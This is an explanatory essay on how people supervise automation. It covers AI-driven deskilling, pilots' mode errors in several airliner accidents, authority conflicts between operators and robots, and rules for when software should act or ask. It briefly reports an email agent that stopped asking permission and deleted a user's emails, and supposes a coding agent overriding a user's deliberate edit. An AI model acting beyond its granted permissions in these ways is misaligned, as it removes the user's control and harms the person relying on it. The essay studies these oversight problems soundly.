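Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth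 that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, is large for so short a time. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Even if the AI caused the drop, we can't tell whether the doctors became less able to recognise adenomas or had got used to waiting for the tool to mark them. The second would be closer to complacency, carried over into examinations without the tool. Either way, the patients in those examinations were worse off, which is the danger Bainbridge described.

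She also worried about people who never acquire the skill. The automated plants of her time were "riding on" the abilities of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them, and randomly assigned half of them an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when checking an agent's work. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference.

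This experiment shows cause and effect better than the Polish study because the researchers assigned the assistant at random. However, it measured learning over a single session, and some of the developers who learned less might have caught up later. It supports Bainbridge's point that people learn a process by working on it and seeing the results, but it doesn't show how much expertise a profession would lose over ten years.

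Losing a skill matters little if a machine is always there and nobody needs the skill any more, as with long division. But a supervisor still needs enough skill to recognise a bad result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on AI get less practice at the critical thinking that supervision requires. They add that the damage could spread if developers train later models on the approvals of people who were no longer checking properly. Approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, would make this worse. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems. Whether months of supervising agents have the same effect on experienced professionals is still largely untested.

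Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by giving them time on a simulator if that was too risky. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems rather than specific responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. A software team could do something similar by having its programmers fix some faults without an agent, though it would lose some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. Some operators in Bainbridge's day already took manual control by choice. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

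## Why are pilots surprised by their own automation?

Airline pilots supervise automation for a living, with far more training than most users of AI agents will get. For most of a flight, a flight management system steers the aircraft and sets the engine power, while the pilots program it, watch it and change its instructions. Even so, the system sometimes does something the pilots didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. Psychologists call this an automation surprise.

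Many of these surprises involve modes, which determine the automation's target and the controls it uses to reach it. Suppose a crew wants to descend to 5,000 feet. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft descends at a rate the pilot has chosen. In level change mode, the engines go to idle and the system raises or lowers the nose to hold a chosen speed. In vertical navigation mode, the aircraft follows a path the computer has calculated from the route the pilots entered. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008).

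Pilots select modes and set simple targets on a panel just below the windscreen, and type the route into a separate keyboard unit. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active. But the system also changes modes without a command. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It also switches modes to prevent danger: if a pilot sets a climb so steep that the aircraft is losing speed, it switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

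### A descent that nobody selected

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, trace part of the cause to a mode called open descent. A pilot normally selects it by dialling in a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. At Bangalore it came on indirectly:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had set earlier, so the system went into a mode for levelling off there.
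2. The pilot dialled in a lower altitude. While the aircraft is levelling off, this is enough to start an open descent, even if the pilot does not pull the knob.
3. The engines went to idle. In open descent the system holds the chosen speed by adjusting the nose, and it disregards any altitude limits in the programmed route.
4. Without engine power, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending very steeply. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to save them.

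This was a mode error. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within 200 feet of the old target, and so had no reason to check the display for a new mode.

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where nothing happens until the user presses a key. Sarter and Woods argue that the concept of mode error that came from this work is too narrow for aircraft. When a machine can change modes by itself, a pilot can also make a mode error by doing nothing.

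### Testing what pilots know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes or features they did not understand. They also described incidents that had surprised them. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew did not correct the cruising altitude in the computer. When the time came to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the aircraft dived at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the computer's planned path.

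The pilots sent 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 about the logic of vertical navigation. Pilots who had a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so these numbers show what kinds of surprise occur better than they show how common each kind is.

To measure what pilots knew about their automation, Sarter and Woods put 20 of them, one at a time, through an hour's simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when something unusual happened or when they had to say what the system would do next.

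| What the pilot had to do or explain | Pilots who could, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed on a programmed descent path | 9 |

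The first row is the most worrying. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it knew only that it was standard procedure. However, the pilots were describing what they would do, and two said afterwards they would have held the levers back by hand.

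An observer sitting behind the pilot also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped pilots operate the system. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to switch on a mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience may not help pilots understand the system. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain five surprises and analysed 178 questionnaires. When an aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. This problem is easy to imagine because a pilot turning by hand at the same angle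 and speed would have it too. The share fell to 21% when an aircraft missed the altitudes on a correctly programmed descent.

One scenario resembled the Bangalore crash in reverse. An aircraft is levelling off from a climb when the pilot selects an altitude below the aircraft, and it keeps climbing. About half the pilots could explain why, at least 23 years after the same trap had played a part in the crash.

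Another 42% had no acceptable explanation at all. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted who would do well.

### Looking without understanding

Pilots might miss a mode change because they do not look at the display, or because they look but do not understand what it means. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, with Sarter, Christopher Wickens and others, tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the modes, and often did not check that a mode they had selected had come on.

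Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes a test in which experimenters set the aircraft to cruise in a mode that would not begin its descent. Four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many were then surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

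So telling those nine pilots to look at the display more often would not have been enough. An eye-tracker records where people look, not what they take in, so some may have been thinking about something else. Others may have read the label correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent.

### Strong, silent and only partly understood

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". They conclude that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot's understanding of it has gaps, and its displays give little indication of what it is doing or will do next. Crews then usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, which can be too late near the ground. For instance, they may notice it when the aircraft flies through the altitude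 where it should have levelled off.

Gaps in pilots' understanding of their automation last because a pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes and rarely meet a situation that would expose a misunderstanding. After the simulator flight, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." Poor displays also make it harder to learn from the surprises that do occur.

Some designers responded to such findings by saying that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had misused it. Woods and Sarter argue that the failure lies in how the pilot and the automation work together, so neither alone is to blame.

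The designers were partly right, since the system at Bangalore followed its rules exactly. But the error becomes more likely when a rule gives the same turn of a knob two very different effects, depending on a difference of 200 feet in altitude.

AI agents can meet the same three conditions. When Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction to ask before acting, she had not commanded the change, had no reason to expect it, and learned of it only when emails began disappearing. The comparison is limited because an aircraft has a fixed list of modes with written rules, which a pilot could in principle learn, while nobody can write such a list for an agent that works out for itself how to do a task.

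### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge of the Airbus A330, which was on autopilot. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The speed readings had become unreliable, most likely because ice had blocked the sensors. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The displays showed no explicit message that the speeds were wrong.

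One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up much too far. Within seconds the other said they had lost the speeds, so they knew roughly what had failed. He also noticed they were climbing and asked his colleague to descend, but the colleague never lowered the nose enough. The aircraft rose from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed down. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

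The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the aircraft, probably made matters worse. Before the emergency, the bars had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. They disappeared when the speed readings failed, and came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode. The BEA thinks the pilot flying was probably trying to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at cruising altitude. If so, the bars would have made the stall warning seem wrong.

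The bars don't fully explain what the pilot did, because he had already pulled the nose up before they came back, and on average he held it slightly higher than they indicated. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, or that an Airbus could not stall. The latter belief is common among pilots, but it depends on the protections that had just been lost.

The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died.

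### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the sequence of events in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a level change mode, but the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the system started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the pilots in the cockpit noticed that this put the automatic throttle into a mode called "hold", in which it does not control speed.

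From then on, the pilot expected the automatic throttle to control the speed, but it was no longer doing so. The word "hold" could easily suggest that it was. As the aircraft came down to the correct path, the approach briefly looked right, although the Flight Safety Foundation points out that the idle thrust and high rate of descent were signs of trouble. By the time the crew decided to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

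In both accidents the crew had the authority they needed. The Air France pilots could have lowered the nose, and the Asiana pilots could have pushed the thrust levers forward. (In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, the automation repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots.) After the Asiana investigation, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that "the human must be the boss", Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. But being able to overrule the automation is little use to a pilot who is wrong about what it is doing.

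### What the regulators found

In 2013 a working group of US regulators, airlines and manufacturers reported that pilots still confused modes and made mistakes when programming flight management systems. The group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. But it credited them with routinely dealing with problems before they became accidents.

Later reviews describe similar problems. RASG-PA (2022), an aviation safety group for the Americas, issued an advisory on mode awareness ten years after its first, which had linked mode confusion to aircraft reaching unsafe combinations of speed and height. A working paper for ICAO (2019), the UN's civil aviation body, called for countries to identify and reduce pilots' dependence on automation. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a more recent ICAO working group concluded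 that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and poor at flying by hand.

These problems do not mean that airlines should go back to flying by hand. ICAO's guide to them, *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, states that automation has contributed substantially to safety around the world. Mauro and colleagues credit it with greatly reducing fatigue-related problems and making navigation more precise. Accident reviews can show how automation contributes to crashes, but not how many it has prevented.

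### Do the remedies work?

The evidence is better on what causes surprises than on how to prevent them. Better feedback is the obvious remedy, but it has to do more than draw attention to a mode change. Boeing's displays already put a green box briefly around a new mode, but the Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World found that pilots missed 30–40% of changes. For the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing, a message such as "will not descend" might have helped more than a brighter label.

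Training could fill the gaps in pilots' understanding. Mumaw found that courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but taught them too little about why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target. Their proposal is sensible, but their study did not test whether such training works. The training would also take time, and one training manager complained to Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that needed more training than airlines had time to give.

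Pilots often ask for simpler automation, which would leave them less to learn. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the system much, because it has to handle complicated routes and changing instructions with little help. But some complexity is avoidable. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 reports concerned data that the computer had rejected, often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Using one version would remove that source of error without any new training.

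Pilots also simplify the system themselves. In the simulator, experienced pilots tended to use the basic modes on the panel when they were busy near the ground, and to program the computer when they had more time. Another training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was when to "click it off". This is good advice if the pilot knows what will stay on. The Asiana pilot clicked off the autopilot, but the automatic throttle stayed on, in a mode that left him to control the speed.

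## What happens when the person and the machine both try to take control?

At San Francisco, neither the Asiana crew nor the automatic throttle was controlling the aircraft's speed. The opposite problem occurs when a person and a machine both try to control the same thing. If they try to use it for incompatible goals, they are in an authority conflict.

The outcome depends on how much authority each has. Suppose a programmer and a coding agent both need to change a file. If neither can pre-empt the other and the agent gets stuck with the file open, the programmer could wait forever. If each can pre-empt the other, the programmer can undo the agent's change and the agent can restore it, over and over.

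The person and the machine can conflict even when both want the same result. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais imagine two agents that both want an aircraft at 5,000 feet. One agent's information puts the aircraft at 6,000 feet and the other's puts it at 4,000, so one tries to descend while the other tries to climb. They call this a knowledge conflict.

They also describe a real one, from a July 2011 test of an unmanned helicopter belonging to Onera, the French aerospace laboratory. The helicopter was flying itself to its first waypoint when it began to rain. A safety pilot cut off the automation with a switch and took over to land, and happened to fly over the waypoint on the way. The software could not detect the position of the switch, so it recorded the first leg as complete. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed control back, the helicopter set off for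 the second waypoint. The team had expected it to resume the first leg, and nobody understood what it was doing.

The safety pilot was guaranteed control because the software could not take the helicopter back, but the software had no record that the pilot had taken over. Pizziol and colleagues suggest either making a change of control a joint decision or informing the other side of it, and they warn that a person may miss or misread the message. A programmer who edits a file halfway through an agent's task can cause the same problem if the agent keeps working from the version it read earlier.

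### Steering a robot that is trying to go home

In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) at ISAE, a French aerospace school, staged an authority conflict to see how people would react. Thirteen staff members, all of whom had operated robots before, searched for a target with a real robot, seeing only what its camera showed. The robot drove itself to the search area, and the operator then took over with a joystick to read two short messages on the target. At that point an experimenter triggered a low-battery alarm, and the robot started to return to base.

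The screen showed this in three places. The battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode display flashed "Supervised" twice, and the stage of the mission changed to "Back to base". The operators had practised this failure and knew they should let the robot go. Nine of the 13 kept steering it towards the target anyway. They said afterwards that they had noticed none of the three alarms in the 50 seconds they had. They had spent 95% of that time looking at the camera picture, and none had looked at the battery icon.

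It is less clear whether they looked at the other two alarms. In an earlier account, *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) report on 14 participants, ten of whom did not understand the conflict. Seven of those ten had looked at one or two of the alarms. Two had seen both the new mode and the new stage of the mission but still did not know why the robot was leaving, much like the pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing.

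Tessier and Dehais classify this as pre-emptability on both sides. That seems slightly off by their own definition, because moving the joystick always gave the operator control, and the robot rolled away only when the operator let go. Giving one side the stronger claim to control does not end a conflict if the other side never drops its goal. This conflict continued because the operator did not know why the robot kept leaving, and the robot's software kept to its plan whatever the operator did.

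Adding more alarms might not have helped people who were already missing three. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) instead removed what the operator was looking at. When the battery alarm went off, the robot stopped and the camera picture vanished for one second. A message then explained for three seconds that the battery was failing and the robot was returning to base. The picture came back with the message overlaid for another three seconds.

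All 11 people who received the message understood what was happening, and nine gave control back at once. The 2011 article reports ten, probably because it includes someone who took 26 seconds. The last person deliberately carried on, believing the battery would last. In a comparison group without the message, 8 of 12 people persisted.

The samples are so small that if 9 of 13 people persist, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from 39% to 91%. The results of 9 in 13, 8 in 12 and 10 in 14 may also come largely from the same trials with different exclusions, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. The gap between 8 of 12 and 1 of 11 is harder to explain by chance. But all the participants worked for one of two French aerospace institutions and faced a single kind of failure in a four-minute mission. Regular operators might learn to recognise the robot's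 behaviour or become complacent. Dehais and colleagues recommend the method only as a last resort, because hiding a display can itself be dangerous.

The message resolved a knowledge conflict, but it could not resolve a real disagreement about how long the battery would last. Mercier and colleagues designed software for the robot to handle such cases in three steps. It first looks for a plan that satisfies both goals without changing anyone's authority. If there is none, it looks for a plan that shifts authority, for example by letting the robot steer when the operator gets too close to an obstacle. If that fails too, it drops one of the goals. Their experiment tested only the message, so it doesn't show how people would react to these steps.

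### Hard and soft limits

Aircraft designers settle some conflicts in advance. Airliners can fly safely only within certain speeds, angles and loads, known as the flight envelope, and many have computers that help keep them inside it.

On modern Airbus airliners, the computers normally prevent a stall however far back the pilot pulls the stick, so they have a control guarantee at the edge of the flight envelope. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it. The pilot therefore keeps pre-emptability, and the force required makes accidental use unlikely.

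A hard limit lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead pull back as far as possible without having to judge where the stall begins. But the pilot cannot override it if the computers are wrong about the situation. A pilot who knows better can override a soft limit, but so can one who is confused. The Air France co-pilot, who kept the nose up through almost a minute of stall warnings, might have overridden a soft limit as well.

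A hard limit would have stopped the pilot, but the computers had dropped that protection when the speed readings failed. Hard limits depend on accurate data, so when the data become doubtful, designers can either withdraw the protection, which leaves the pilot without it in an emergency, or let it keep acting on data that may be false.

Dehais and colleagues accept that automation should ideally override a person who is endangering safety. But they argue that this makes little sense while the person is out of the loop and does not understand what the automation is doing, because the two may keep overriding each other.

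### When the pilot gets two opposite orders

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. If two aircraft come too close, TCAS gives each crew a spoken order, known as a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that their orders are compatible, but these orders can still conflict with one from an air traffic controller.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered them to climb and ordered the 757 to descend. On the cockpit recording, one of the Tupolev crew says that the system is telling them to climb, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The crew kept descending, and so did the 757. The aircraft collided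 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

The 757 crew obeyed TCAS and reported this to Zurich air traffic control. The Tupolev crew never told the controller that TCAS had instructed them to climb. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the 757 crew were the only party that the BFU, the German accident investigators, did not criticize.

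But the Tupolev crew had seconds to decide which order to follow, and the guidance for pilots was contradictory. ICAO had advised in 1997 that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicted with the controller. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, however, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, and the BFU thought that pilots could reasonably take this to mean that the controller's orders took priority.

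FlightGlobal's *The BFU accident report made 21 recommendations* reports that the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says. Japan had made the same request after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug. The British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

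It makes sense for TCAS to outrank the controller in those last seconds because it has better information. *ACAS*, a guidance page for controllers, notes that TCAS has altitude data more accurate than radar data and reassesses the danger every second. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the original clearance. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. Responsibility therefore moves with authority, as the HAVEit researchers recommended.

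TCAS has no such authority over the pilots. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the machine gives the order but the pilots have to carry it out and can still ignore it. A bulletin from EASA warns that some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they judge the situation by eye. It adds that how promptly the crew responds affects the system's performance more than anything else.

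### The Boeing 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, the crew failed to overcome software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, concentrates on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610.

MCAS could push the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On this flight it relied on a single sensor on the left side, which was giving false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and kept shaking. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, as pilots normally do after take-off, they unknowingly armed MCAS,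 which soon began pushing the nose down.

A 737 pilot can usually stop the stabiliser from moving the wrong way by pulling back on the column, which trips a switch under the floor that cuts off the motor. But the designers intended MCAS to act while the pilot was pulling back, so they disabled the switch while MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped a faulty autopilot from moving the stabiliser but didn't stop MCAS, and the pilot might not know which was moving it. Barshi and colleagues point out that the aircraft would seem unpredictable to the pilot even though its designers could predict its behaviour perfectly.

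The captain could use a thumb switch on his controls to interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back. He did so after each push, and each time MCAS started again, 21 times in all. Each could pre-empt the other, and control passed back and forth between them. The captain's corrections did not stop the software from acting on the same false reading.

The captain then handed the aircraft to the first officer without mentioning the corrections. Barshi and colleagues think he may not have been fully aware of making them, with the column shaking in his hands throughout. The first officer did not use the thumb switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Earlier, the captain had briefly extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but they came back in, and the published transcript of the cockpit recording does not show why.

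The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew supposedly did, and had refreshed their training on how to disable it, but they crashed too. Telling pilots about the software was necessary but not enough, because they also had to recognise MCAS amid a stall warning and several other alerts, and then disable it while it was still pushing the nose down.

The software had too much authority under the HAVEit rule that nobody should have more authority than ability. It could repeatedly push the nose down based on one sensor, and it had no reliable way to detect that the sensor was wrong. The pilots had the authority to stop it, but lacked the knowledge or the time to do so well.

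Barshi and colleagues propose that designers formally describe how a system behaves and compare that description with what its users will believe. They found the problem with the control column this way, but only after the accidents, when they knew where to look.

### Robots and operators who can both switch control

MCAS acted on false data. Robot experiments show that conflict can also arise when the data are correct but the software has no information about what the person is trying to do.

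*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes software that compares a robot's movement with the movement it needs to reach its goal. If the difference becomes too large, the software switches from manual to automatic driving, or the other way round. The operator can also switch at any time. In a simulation, people did better when both they and the software could switch than when only they could.

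Twelve people then drove a real robot around a university building, looking for hazard signs and "victims" (a toy meerkat for a living one, a teddy bear for a dead one). Control changed hands an average of 15.08 times per run when both the operator and the software could switch it, compared with 9.08 when only the operator could. The software made 3.42 of the 15.08 switches, so the operators also switched more often themselves when they shared that power. Runs took 350 seconds on average, compared with 328 when only the operator could switch, but the difference was not statistically significant.

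Chiou and colleagues trace the problem to moments when an operator left the planned path, for instance to read a sign more closely. The software treated this as poor driving and switched to automatic. The operator, who had not finished, switched back. After each switch, the software could not switch again for a couple of seconds, but the operator often needed longer. People had less reason to leave the path in the simulation, which may explain why the arrangement worked better there.

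A coding agent could make the same mistake. If a user changes a line without telling the agent why, and a test then fails, the agent may "repair" the line. The user can at least tell the agent the reason, whereas the robot's operators had no way to explain their actions to the software.

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, gave the robot software two more kinds of information. A webcam estimated whether the operator was facing the screen, and a program worked out from the robot's path where the operator was probably heading. They also ranked the rules for switching, so that the first one that applied decided the matter. In outline:

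1. If the operator is looking away, the software keeps control, or takes it if the robot is moving.
2. If the operator is driving and seems to be exploring something, the software leaves them in control, even if the robot is far from its planned path.
3. Otherwise, the software switches if the robot is doing badly, unless it is reversing, which may mean that the operator is backing out of a tight spot.

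An inattentive operator therefore yields to the software, and the software yields to an attentive operator who is exploring. Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster site:

| Average per trial | Old version | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by the participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Switches made by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
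| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

Conflicts fell by about half, and ten people finished without a collision, up from five. Neither the time taken nor the workload changed significantly. People still had four or five conflicts in a run of less than five minutes. The researchers introduced the ranking and the extra information together, so their separate effects are unknown. They also want to repeat the experiment with trained operators, because their participants varied widely in skill.

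The direction someone faces is also a crude measure of attention. The nine operators at ISAE were staring at the screen while they steered their robot back to the target. Under these rules, the software would probably have treated them as attentive and exploring, and left them in control as the battery ran down.

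## When should control change hands, and who should decide?

The direction someone is facing is only one of the signs software can use to decide when control should change hands. Adaptive automation reallocates work according to set criteria while the work is going on. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, groups these criteria into events, measurements of the operator and models of the operator.

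Events are the simplest trigger for a change of control, because the software only has to detect that something has happened. Aegis, a naval combat system, has a small set of rules that determine how it operates in battle. In one mode the crew controls everything, in another the system prepares the weapon but a person must press the fire button, and in a third the system defends the ship alone because a person might be too slow. However, event triggers treat all operators alike, even though the same event can overload one and hardly trouble another.

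Measuring how well the operator is doing takes account of such differences. But the software can detect a drop in performance only after it happens, when help may come too late. Performance is also hard to measure when the operator is mostly watching, because they do so little. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describe a program that instead uses signals from the brain, heart and eyes to estimate whether the operator needs help. It is trained on recordings from the same operator or similar ones. Help at the wrong moment interrupts the operator and adds to their workload. Inagaki notes that the sensors can be expensive or react to brief fluctuations, and that some people will not want a machine monitoring them all the time.

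A model of the operator can predict an overload. For example, it might predict that two tasks will interfere with each other because both need spatial thinking, but that a spatial task and a verbal one will not. Good models are hard to build, though, and a switch of control based on a wrong prediction can itself be an automation surprise.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with manual work or fixed automation. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35. The gains were largest when the operator's state triggered the switch, and smallest and least consistent when performance did. Some operators worried about "being taken over" when they faltered. Johnson included systems in which the user decides when to switch, so these averages do not show that the machine should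 decide.

Tessier and Dehais add that most triggers for changing control depend on the mission, so designers cannot reuse them elsewhere. A heart rate monitor might detect that a pilot is overloaded, but not that a programmer has misunderstood what an agent is about to delete.

### Giving a task back to keep people alert

Most adaptive systems take work away from a busy person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried giving work to the person instead, as a remedy for complacency. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic system looked after the engine readings, and they also had to notice when that system failed.

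In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took it over only if they had monitored it badly until then. For the remaining participants, the task stayed automated throughout. All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over the task detected significantly more failures than before, even though it was automated again.

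This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the plant by hand for part of each shift. It also suggests that a performance trigger could be useful, since people who are monitoring well can be left alone. However, the experiment continued for at most 40 minutes after the manual period, so we don't know how often people would need another turn at manual control.

Handing control back and forth frequently could also disrupt people's performance. Inagaki describes an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles had this effect.

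### Act, ask or do nothing

A system can also base the decision on what the user probably wants. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to arrange meetings. If someone wrote "lunch on Thursday?", LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes how it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

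Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Then:

EU(act) = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × U(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(nothing, unwanted)

Call the advantage of acting when the user wants it the gain, and the disadvantage of acting when the user does not want it the loss. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss. Solving for p gives the threshold:

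p* = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If a right action gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the system should act only if it is more than 90% (9 ÷ 10) sure that the user wants the action.

The machine can also ask the user before acting. Suppose the interruption subtracts 0.2 points and the user answers at once and correctly. The user approves the action only if they want it, so the expected utility of asking is p − 0.2. Doing nothing scores 0, and acting without asking scores p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9.

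| Probability that the user wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −8.00 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −4.00 | Ask |
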